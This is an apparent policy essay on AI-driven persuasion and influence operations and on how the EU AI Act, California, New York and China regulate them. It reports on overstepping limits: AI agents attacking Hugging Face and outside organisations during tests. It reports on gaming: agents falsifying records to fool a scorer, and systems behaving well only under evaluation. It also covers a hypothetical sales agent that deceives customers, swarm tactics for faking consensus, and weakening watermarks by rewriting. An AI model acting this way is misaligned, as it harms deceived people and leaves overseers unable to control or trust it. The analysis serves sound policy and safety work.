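Many people fear an AI that knows them well enough to find their weak spots. The best-known evidence for this fear comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a topic for ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent who lacked them of bringing the participant closer to its side. Without them, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant.

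That 81% is a change in odds, which sounds larger than it is. It means GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, leaving out ties. The margin of error was also wide, from 26% to 161%. In September 2026 the researchers corrected the P value for the difference between GPT-4 with and without the personal facts from 0.04 to 0.07, which is above the usual threshold for significance. In their *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) now say they cannot conclude from this comparison alone that personalisation helped.

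Larger experiments have found little benefit from personalising messages. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving models personal information, and the average gain was 0.43 of a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. None of these models had read years of their target's private messages, so the fear may still come true, but it has hardly any experimental support so far.

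### Signing up and joining in

What people do matters more to a government than a change in their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive chat with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

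Listing facts in the chats changed the most opinions but won the fewest signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

This bears on the danger of war because a propagandist may not need to change anyone's mind. In May 2025, as the fakes about India and Pakistan spread, some nationalists already wanted war. An AI that got such people to march or to threaten their politicians could add to the pressure on a government. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can get people to do something risky.

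### From a paid survey to daily life

A survey experiment measures the effect of a persuasive conversation that most people would never start in daily life. The researchers pay people to take part, nobody else is competing for their attention, and they usually answer questions within minutes of the conversation. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

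Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta, offering people a dollar to talk to their chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. If each of those conversations had moved an opinion by 10 points, the average change among everyone who saw the advertisement would have been less than a tenth of a point.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the best test so far of AI persuasion outside a survey. The researchers built an assistant like ChatGPT and paid 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told some people's assistants to argue against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other people had an ordinary assistant for the full eight weeks,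 and some of them then had one openly persuasive chat.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The single open chat moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open chat by about 21.

The hidden persuasion failed partly because the assistant seldom had an opening. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But rarity was not the only reason, since people whose conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a chat about something else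 is much less persuasive than a real discussion.

The comparison is slightly unfair to hidden persuasion, because the researchers measured the open chat's effect immediately, while the effects of earlier hidden remarks had weeks to fade. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for such a remark within the last day, the effect was 0.099, which is larger but still less than a third of the open chat's.

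Users were also slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Suspicion may weaken persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), people who read a short warning before talking to a persuasive model were less persuaded by it.

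These results should reassure anyone who fears that an AI company could secretly sway a population with a one-line instruction to its model. They do not rule out a modest effect. The margin of error on the ballot figure runs from a 1.6-point shift opposite to the intended direction to a 3.7-point shift in the intended direction, and many elections are decided by less than that. A company could also train its model to persuade, which the researchers did not try.

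A war scare would remove the main obstacle, which is that people hardly ever raise politics with a chatbot in ordinary times. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September 2026. If missiles were flying, many people would ask their assistants what was going on, so the openings that the researchers struggled to create would be common. Nobody has run an experiment under those conditions.

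### Price and volume

AI has made persuasive text extremely cheap to produce. In the trials by Chen and colleagues, the computing for one conversation cost about five cents, and nearly all the remaining cost was for recruiting the participant. They estimated a total cost of $48 to $74 per voter persuaded by a chatbot, compared with $100 per voter persuaded by video advertisements.

That apparent saving depends on Chen and colleagues' very generous assumption that chatbots would be as persuasive in real life as in the survey, while advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect. That was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbots. The estimate also dates from 2025, before the more persuasive models arrived. It would be rash to conclude from it that AI has made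 changing minds cheaper.

The evidence on volume is better. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russian-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones.

It doesn't follow that more people believed the site. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI propaganda were overblown, because the internet already held far more false stories than anyone had time to read. In their view, propagandists lack people's attention and trust, and AI doesn't provide either. Three years later, their argument has held up well. It explains both why Chen and colleagues had difficulty recruiting people and why the hidden persuasion was weak.

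Their argument applies best to stories that compete openly for readers, and less well to stories published under a stolen identity, which brings attention and trust with it. In 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House moved the stock market because it came from the Associated Press's own account.

AI is already helping people steal accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacker group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used Claude to automate much of its work, including its phishing emails. The group took over victims' WhatsApp accounts, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It seems to have wanted only to read their messages. But someone who controls an official's account can usually send messages from it too, and a false order sent that way could do more harm than many posts from strangers.

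### Operations seen in use

Most of what AI companies have caught so far is less impressive. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a fake research institute, supposedly based in Israel, that published an index of national "sovereignty" flattering to Russia. Its operators used ChatGPT to write posts and comments in English and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. They did not use it to write the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of these and found 34 had been copied from elsewhere, including one on migration that the site credited to a professor of food science.

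Most of the posts received few views, though some related channels on the messaging service Telegram had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation near the bottom of the third of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far they spread. OpenAI thought the institute mattered more than the audience it had reached, because the operators could have gone on using it as a respectable-looking source.

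Chinese operators have used AI for office work. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 that a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement had asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that the chatbot had refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on a much wider effort. That effort included thousands of fake accounts, some of which reported dissidents to social media companies for supposed violations, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). This tactic aims to silence people, so it can work without persuading readers.

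A refusal by one model may not stop an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different stages of their work.

In June OpenAI banned two more groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that had targeted American debates about AI (OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). Some of the users posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to keep criticising the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social networks and manage conversations there automatically, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*.

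None of these accounts of operations reports a measured change in anyone's opinion. The operators gained speed, better English and some automation, but people still ran the campaigns.

### The AI swarm

An AI swarm would need far fewer people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. The agents need very little supervision and can operate on several platforms at once. The article's 22 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

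A swarm would begin by mapping who talks to whom on a social network and picking out receptive communities. Each agent would join one of these as an ordinary member, with its own face, slang and posting habits, and might chat about harmless things for months. The agents would then introduce the same idea in different words in different places, see which versions people liked, and drop the rest. They would also praise each other's posts.

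A swarm would fake agreement by making one person's view look like the view of many unconnected people. People judge what is true partly by what others seem to think, and independent agreement does deserve more weight than repetition by one person. A swarm could therefore succeed even if no single message was persuasive, and experiments with one chatbot and one listener would not detect this effect.

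Investigators could detect older networks of fake accounts because the accounts posted the same text at the same moment. A swarm would not do this, so investigators would need to find subtler signs of coordination.

Schroeder and colleagues wrote a policy article and did not build a swarm or test one on people. They call the harms they describe "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, the press and politicians respond. Others have shown that parts of the idea work.

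| Ability | Observed so far | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Holding personas | Operators had ChatGPT help them pose as Americans and immigrants | Thousands of agents that remain in character for years |
| Joining groups | AI accounts argued unnoticed on a Reddit forum | Agents that choose vulnerable communities themselves |
| Adapting | A model picked the replies most likely to persuade | Millions of small tests on live audiences |
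| Coordinating | About 1,200 agents shared a message board in OpenAI's hacking test | Campaigns that run with almost no human help |
| Faking agreement | Fake accounts supported an influencer | A false majority that changes what a country believes |

In the Reddit case, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over four months, and some invented personal histories, including one of a rape victim. The researchers' draft put the accounts' success rate at three to six times that of human commenters, but they never published it because of the outcry after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The accounts did not work as a swarm, and people on that forum have asked for counterarguments, but the accounts mixed with real users for months without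 those users noticing.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Gian Marco Orlando and colleagues simulated a social network in which AI agents ran an influence campaign. The agents coordinated almost as well when they only knew who their teammates were as when they could discuss plans and vote on them. So an operator might not need to manage such agents closely. But the audience was also made up of AI agents, so the simulation cannot show whether people would have believed the campaign.

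Companies can make their own models harder to use for influence operations. Anthropic tested its models in April 2026 on long conversations that imitated coordinated influence operations, and Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, according to the website AI Productivity. With safeguards on, Anthropic's newer models refused nearly every task that required them to run an operation autonomously. But someone running an influence operation can download an open model and remove such safeguards.

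These sources contain no confirmed case of a complete swarm. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for older networks of fake accounts, because a good swarm would be hard to tell from a crowd of real people.

### Counting posts, views and minds

Posts and views are the easiest things to count but the least informative about whether manipulation changed anyone's mind. Posts from fake accounts may have no readers, and their views may come from other fake accounts or from people who scrolled past. Even people who read a post closely may already have agreed with it.

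Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's campaign before the 2016 American election, and that researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Most of those heavily exposed users were strong Republicans, so the campaign largely reached people who already supported Trump. They add that the Russians also wanted to spread distrust, and a survey of voting intentions would not measure that.

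To measure whether propaganda changed people's minds, a researcher needs to know what similar people who did not see it thought. Experiments provide this comparison by choosing at random who sees the propaganda, but nobody can ask a hostile government to do that. The operators may not know their effect either. Some of the Chinese accounts that OpenAI banned in June had used ChatGPT to polish their work reports, and employees who must report progress have a strong incentive to count posts. Outsiders who treat such counts as a measure of influence will overestimate the operation, and its own managers may do the same.

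Studying only detected operations creates a different problem. Anthropic says its report covers the most notable and novel cases it has found rather than typical misuse, which makes misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is. But companies see only what people do with their own models, and careful operators are the hardest to catch. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

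The small effects found so far are therefore good evidence about public campaigns to change many people's opinions, but not about a lie meant for a handful of people, such as the anonymous tip in Musk's example.

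## Writing rules for AI developers and operators

In 2017, Governor Ducey asked Musk what the rules for AI would be, apart from an order to slow down, and Musk never gave him an example. Several governments have since written AI rules. Each had to decide whom the rules would cover, what they would require, who would check compliance, and what would happen if someone broke them.

The European Union has written the most detailed rules, in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It bans harmful manipulation by AI systems of any size and puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable models. The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, began enforcing these rules with national authorities on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

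### Whom to cover

A government can choose which companies to regulate based on the computing power they use, what their models can do, their revenue, or how people use their products.

Computing power is the easiest to measure, and a developer can work it out before training begins. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU presumes that any general-purpose model above 10²⁵ poses systemic risk, which in the Act means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, so their rules would not cover this model.

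Training the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters, took only about 7% of the computing power set as the EU's threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues still made it as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so computing power is a poor guide to how well a model can manipulate people. It is probably a better guide to the risk of losing control of AI, which depends on planning, hacking and other skills that have improved greatly with scale.

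A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed the extra duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed 10²⁵ and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or take capability into account.

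Capability is closer to what a government cares about, but nobody knows what a model can do until somebody has trained and tested it. A developer that wants to avoid the duties also has a reason not to test its models thoroughly. A revenue threshold is simple to check and spares universities and start-ups, but a company that spent billions on research and sold nothing would escape the rules. Rules based on use can cover a small model as easily as a large one, though an authority usually learns about a harmful use only after it has begun.

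From a legislator's point of view, the EU's combination of methods seems sensible to me. It uses computing power as a first filter for the heaviest duties and bans certain uses for everyone.

### The ban on manipulative systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists harmful manipulation first among the nine practices that the Act prohibits. The Commission explained the ban in guidelines in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably start from them. An authority has to establish every element of the ban and a plausible causal link between them.

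First, the technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. "Purposefully" is misleading, because no human has to intend the manipulation. The guidelines include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or because manipulation received better ratings in training. A chatbot that merely gets a fact wrong does not normally count, provided its supplier has warned users and taken precautions.

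The technique must also distort somebody's behaviour, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done. An authority can act before this happens if it is reasonably likely. It would normally consider the effect on the average member of the affected group, but it can consider the effect on one person if the system tailored its messages to them.

The distortion has to come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which separates manipulation from lawful persuasion. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) draw a similar line between AI that persuades with relevant facts and sound reasoning and AI that exploits people's biases or misrepresents information. A chatbot that openly argues its case with accurate facts is lawful, even if it changes many people's minds. It is harder to classify a model like the GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, which made more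 false claims when told to use information. Nobody had told it to lie, but an operator who knew of this tendency would struggle to argue that the false claims were unforeseeable.

Finally, the decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Under the guidelines, this mainly means physical, psychological, financial or economic harm to the person deceived or to others. An authority would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, and how many people it affects. Broader harm to society can add to these, but a changed vote would probably not be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the overall threshold high and some of the conditions highly subjective.

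A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the guidelines, authorities should interpret the ban narrowly, partly because the fines are so large.

### Three cases

Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely man that it will be heartbroken if he logs off. If he only stays another half-hour, the harm is too small for the ban to apply. If the same pressure makes him spend his savings or hurt himself, the ban probably applies, even if the company only wanted him to use its product more. The guidelines give the similar example of a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water until one of them has a heart attack.

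Suppose a foreign army runs a swarm of fake citizens who warn that a neighbouring country is about to attack. This is plainly deceptive, but an authority would struggle to show that the swarm changed what people did, since researchers could not detect such an effect even from Russia's 2016 campaign. A riot that injured people would count as significant harm, but a more hostile public mood probably would not.

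A more basic obstacle is that the Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and this exclusion can cover private contractors. A lawyer might argue that deceiving another country's public has nothing to do with national security, which the Court of Justice has defined as protecting the essential functions of the state. Even if that argument succeeded, the only result would be a fine that the army would not pay. If the army used a commercial chatbot, however, the chatbot's supplier would still be subject to the Act because the product also has civilian uses. The ban can therefore apply to the supplier, which must take feasible steps against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

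European governments benefit from the same exclusion. It would exempt a system that only summarised intelligence for a general, even though a forged report in such a summary is one of the more realistic ways AI could contribute to a war.

In the third case, an insurance company gives an AI agent the goal of selling policies. The agent learns that customers buy sooner if it invents a deadline, and begins doing so routinely. The guidelines cover this because they include systems that learn to deceive when deception improves their performance. If customers lose a lot of money on policies they did not need, the ban applies to the insurer, and also to the agent's supplier if the supplier failed to take reasonable precautions. The ban does not apply if customers overpay by a few euros, though ordinary consumer law might.

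Musk's portfolio manager is an extreme version of this agent, and the ban fits it well. The AI deceives a missile crew, the crew fires when it otherwise would not have, and people die. The military exclusion would not protect the AI's owner, because the AI's purpose is commercial. But the Act would apply only if the supplier or owner were connected to the EU or the AI's output were used there, and any fine would come after the airliner had been shot down. The ban could prevent the disaster only if it worried companies enough that they tested their agents beforehand.

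### Duties on the most capable models

Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and hacking. The Act describes these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to fulfil them. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

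Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework that sorts risks into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when its models will reach a tier none of them has reached yet. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The developer then identifies the model's risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and reassesses the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this cycle continues until every risk is acceptable.

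The chapter also requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, including during development. Testing during development is important because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. But the developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so a company willing to accept more risk could follow the procedure fully and still release a more dangerous model.

Every developer who signs the Code must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The second group is relevant to Musk's claim about war because a lie meant for a president may never reach the public. Developers must look for the ability to manipulate before anyone has exploited it, whereas the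 ban applies only once there is a harmful use.

In the Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It lists deception and evading oversight among the possible causes. A model that forged records to mislead its developer would therefore fall under loss of control, while one that wrote propaganda on request would fall under manipulation. An agent that deceived the public on its own initiative could raise both risks.

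The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the deadlines don't make developers find out any sooner.

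### Testing for manipulation

A developer needs to find out how often its model manipulates people when nobody has asked it to, and how well the manipulation works.

To measure how often a model manipulates people, testers can give it ordinary goals that manipulation would serve, such as selling a policy or keeping a user in conversation. They run thousands of conversations with simulated customers, and people or a second model then mark every false claim, invented deadline and threat. To measure how well the manipulation works, testers need real volunteers. They could randomly assign each volunteer to a manipulative version of the model, an honest version or neither, and then see how each group divides a sum of money. The comparison between the first two groups matters most, because it separates the effect of manipulation from that of honest persuasion.

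Even if testers find no manipulation in 3,000 conversations, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A product that holds 10 million conversations a day could still manipulate people in nearly 10,000 of them. The estimate also holds only if the model behaves the same way with customers as it does in tests. The Commission's guidelines cite a system that behaves well only during evaluation as an example of a deceptive technique. Developers therefore need to keep checking after release, as the Code requires.

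To test for the false consensus that a swarm creates, a developer would have to run many agents together on a simulated social network with human volunteers.

### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires openness. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Its requirements are close to the fact-finding stage of the agency Musk described to Ducey.

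SB 53 is narrower than the EU's Code. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An AI that helped a propagandist persuade a country to go to war would not clearly fit any of these categories.

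The law also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did falsify some records, though they were trying to fool an automatic scorer.

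New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version that drops this ban and is much closer to California's law. But it gives developers less time to report incidents than California does, and it creates an office to oversee them.

China regulates services more than models. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches a public AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people. The draft barred them from using emotional traps to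 lead users into unreasonable decisions. It did not require significant harm, so it would cover the companion chatbot even in its milder form.

China therefore comes closest to Musk's idea of approval before release. But its officials also check whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable. The 2023 measures also do not cover research that a company does not release to the public, so they would not apply to a test like OpenAI's.

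| | EU | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heaviest duties fall on** | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same as California | Public services that could sway opinion |
| **Main requirement** | Assess and reduce risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Pass an assessment before launch |
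| **Time to report an incident** | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Generally 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents |
| **Enforcer** | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | Cyberspace Administration |
| **Penalty** | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

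The penalties differ greatly in size. At its second-quarter 2026 rate of revenue, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes, while 3% of a year's revenue would be about $800 million. A developer that expected to gain billions by rushing would not slow down to avoid California's fine, though it might fear the publicity.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks of receiving them. In August it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By 9 October it had also demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI systems that had escaped control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Office questioned Anthropic because one of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside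 organisations during tests.

Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked for more. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

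Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it had not fined either company.

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Under the Commission's guidelines, this exemption leaves developers free to experiment even with manipulative techniques. Yet the Code says developers should manage systemic risks during development too. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. If it does not,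 the EU's duties on developers would not apply at the stage when the clearest loss of control so far took place, and legislators would need to amend the Act.

The AI Office may also have too few people. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, but the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the safety unit. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to alert the office to systemic risks, and they held a special meeting about loss of control in October. However, they only advise the office part-time and do not carry out inspections.

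Without enough inspectors, a regulator has to rely heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify how much computing power a developer used and what its tests found, and they want the Commission to be ready to remove models from the market.

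California's SB 53 has the same weakness. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. A company that writes its own rules can usually find an interpretation that suits it. But because the framework was public, outsiders could at least notice the possible breach.

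### Hostile states and downloadable models

No fine will deter a foreign intelligence service, but rules can make its work harder by requiring commercial suppliers to detect and ban its accounts, as OpenAI has done with Russian and Chinese operators. A state that trains its own models does not need those suppliers. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement, but a promise not to run swarms would be very hard to verify. A swarm can run on ordinary rented computers, so inspectors could not count swarms the way they count missile silos.

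A state also doesn't need to train a model if it can download one. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run it privately and remove its safeguards with further training. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from the ban on manipulation. In practice, though, developers cannot see what people do with a model after publishing it, or take it back, so monitoring and incident reporting lose most of their value.

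A rule for these models therefore has to apply before release. It could require the developer to remove the safeguards, train the model to persuade, and test the result, since others can be expected to make the same changes. If the altered model were too dangerous, the developer would have to keep the original private. But the rule would protect people only from models whose developers obeyed it, and a model published in another country is just as easy to download.

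### Manipulation that nobody ordered

The insurer's sales agent shows how hard it is to catch an AI that manipulates people without being told to. Its developer might discover this behaviour before release, but only by testing the model on sales. If the agent ran on a small model, the developer would have no duty under the Act to assess systemic risks. The insurer would see its sales rise and have little reason to investigate. Customers would think the deadline was real, so few would complain.

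Incident reporting would not help until someone discovered the deception. Even then, the false deadlines would count as a catastrophe under California's law only if they caused more than $1 billion in damage, or deaths and injuries on a similar scale. The EU's ban would apply much sooner, since it requires neither intent nor a large model, but an authority would still have to learn what the agent had told its customers.

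A simpler rule could require any company that lets an agent deal with the public to keep a record of the agent's messages and regularly check a random sample for false claims. If 5% of the messages contained an invented deadline, a sample of 100 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. Someone would still have to notice that the deadline was false, but the insurer knows its own deadlines. The check would work even if the victims didn't realise that the agent had deceived them and nobody knew why it had. It would work less well against an agent capable of falsifying the records, so they should be kept in a separate system that the agent cannot alter.

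## Writing rules for content, accounts and platforms

A hostile army will not obey rules about building or using AI, but governments can still make its false messages less likely to deceive people. Governments can require honest companies to mark their AI's output, give people ways to check who sent a message, and make platforms look for fake accounts. These measures act at different steps between a fabricated message and a war.

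| Measure | Step it could break | Who requires it now |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and labels | The message appears authentic | EU, China, California |
| Signed records of origin | The message appears authentic, or nobody believes the correction | An EU code, for companies that sign it |
| Email authentication | The message appears authentic | The US government, for its civilian agencies, and large email providers |
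| Disclosure of bots | People believe the message | EU, and California for sales and elections |
| Proof that an account belongs to a person | The message reaches the public | China, through real-name registration |
| Searches for coordinated accounts | The message reaches the public | EU, for the largest platforms |
| Direct lines between governments | Nobody corrects the mistake in time | Agreements between pairs of states |

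### A watermark made of word choices

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that software can detect but readers don't notice. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and it usually has several good candidates for the next one. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a method in 2023 that uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half. The model then slightly favours green words. The division changes at every word, so the text reads normally, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count the green words.

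If each word counts as one token, a 200-word text written by a person would contain about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If the detector finds 140 green words, the text is z = (140 − 100)/√50, or about 5.7, standard deviations above the expected number. Only about one human text in 130 million would score that high.

Editing weakens the pattern. If somebody rewrites half of the text, the new words will be green only half the time, so the count falls to about 120 and the score to 2.8. About 1 in 350 human texts score at least that high, so a platform that flagged every text with such a score would wrongly accuse nearly 3,000 people for every million human-written posts. Researchers are trying to make the pattern survive rewording. *AliMark* (2026), for example, uses a watermark in whole sentences instead of single words.

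Watermarks are harder to detect in short messages. If 70% of the words in a 20-word message are green, as in the longer text, that is 14 words, and about 6% of human messages of that length would have 14 or more. The EU's code of practice for marking AI content therefore does not ask for a watermark in text under 200 tokens, and the anonymous tip in Musk's example would need only about ten.

People who run a downloaded model on their own computers can also usually leave out the watermark. So although a watermark can show that a text came from a particular company's model, the lack of one does not show that a person wrote the text.

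### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (*Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, ai-act-law.eu) requires AI suppliers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Organisations that use AI must disclose when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility.

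These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, though suppliers had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

The Act does not prescribe a marking technique, but the code of practice does. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), companies that sign the code must normally mark each file with at least signed metadata (information stored alongside the content) and a hidden watermark. Text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Signatories must also offer free detectors, although Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that they may restrict the less reliable text detectors to experts such as fact-checkers.

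By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. The news-industry standards body IPTC (2026) points out that fact-checkers now have to upload a suspicious image to each AI company's detector separately. That wastes time in a crisis, when a correction is useful only if it comes early.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). The list did not include Musk's xAI, the image generator Midjourney or DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of downloadable models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline must show in another way that they comply with Article 50.

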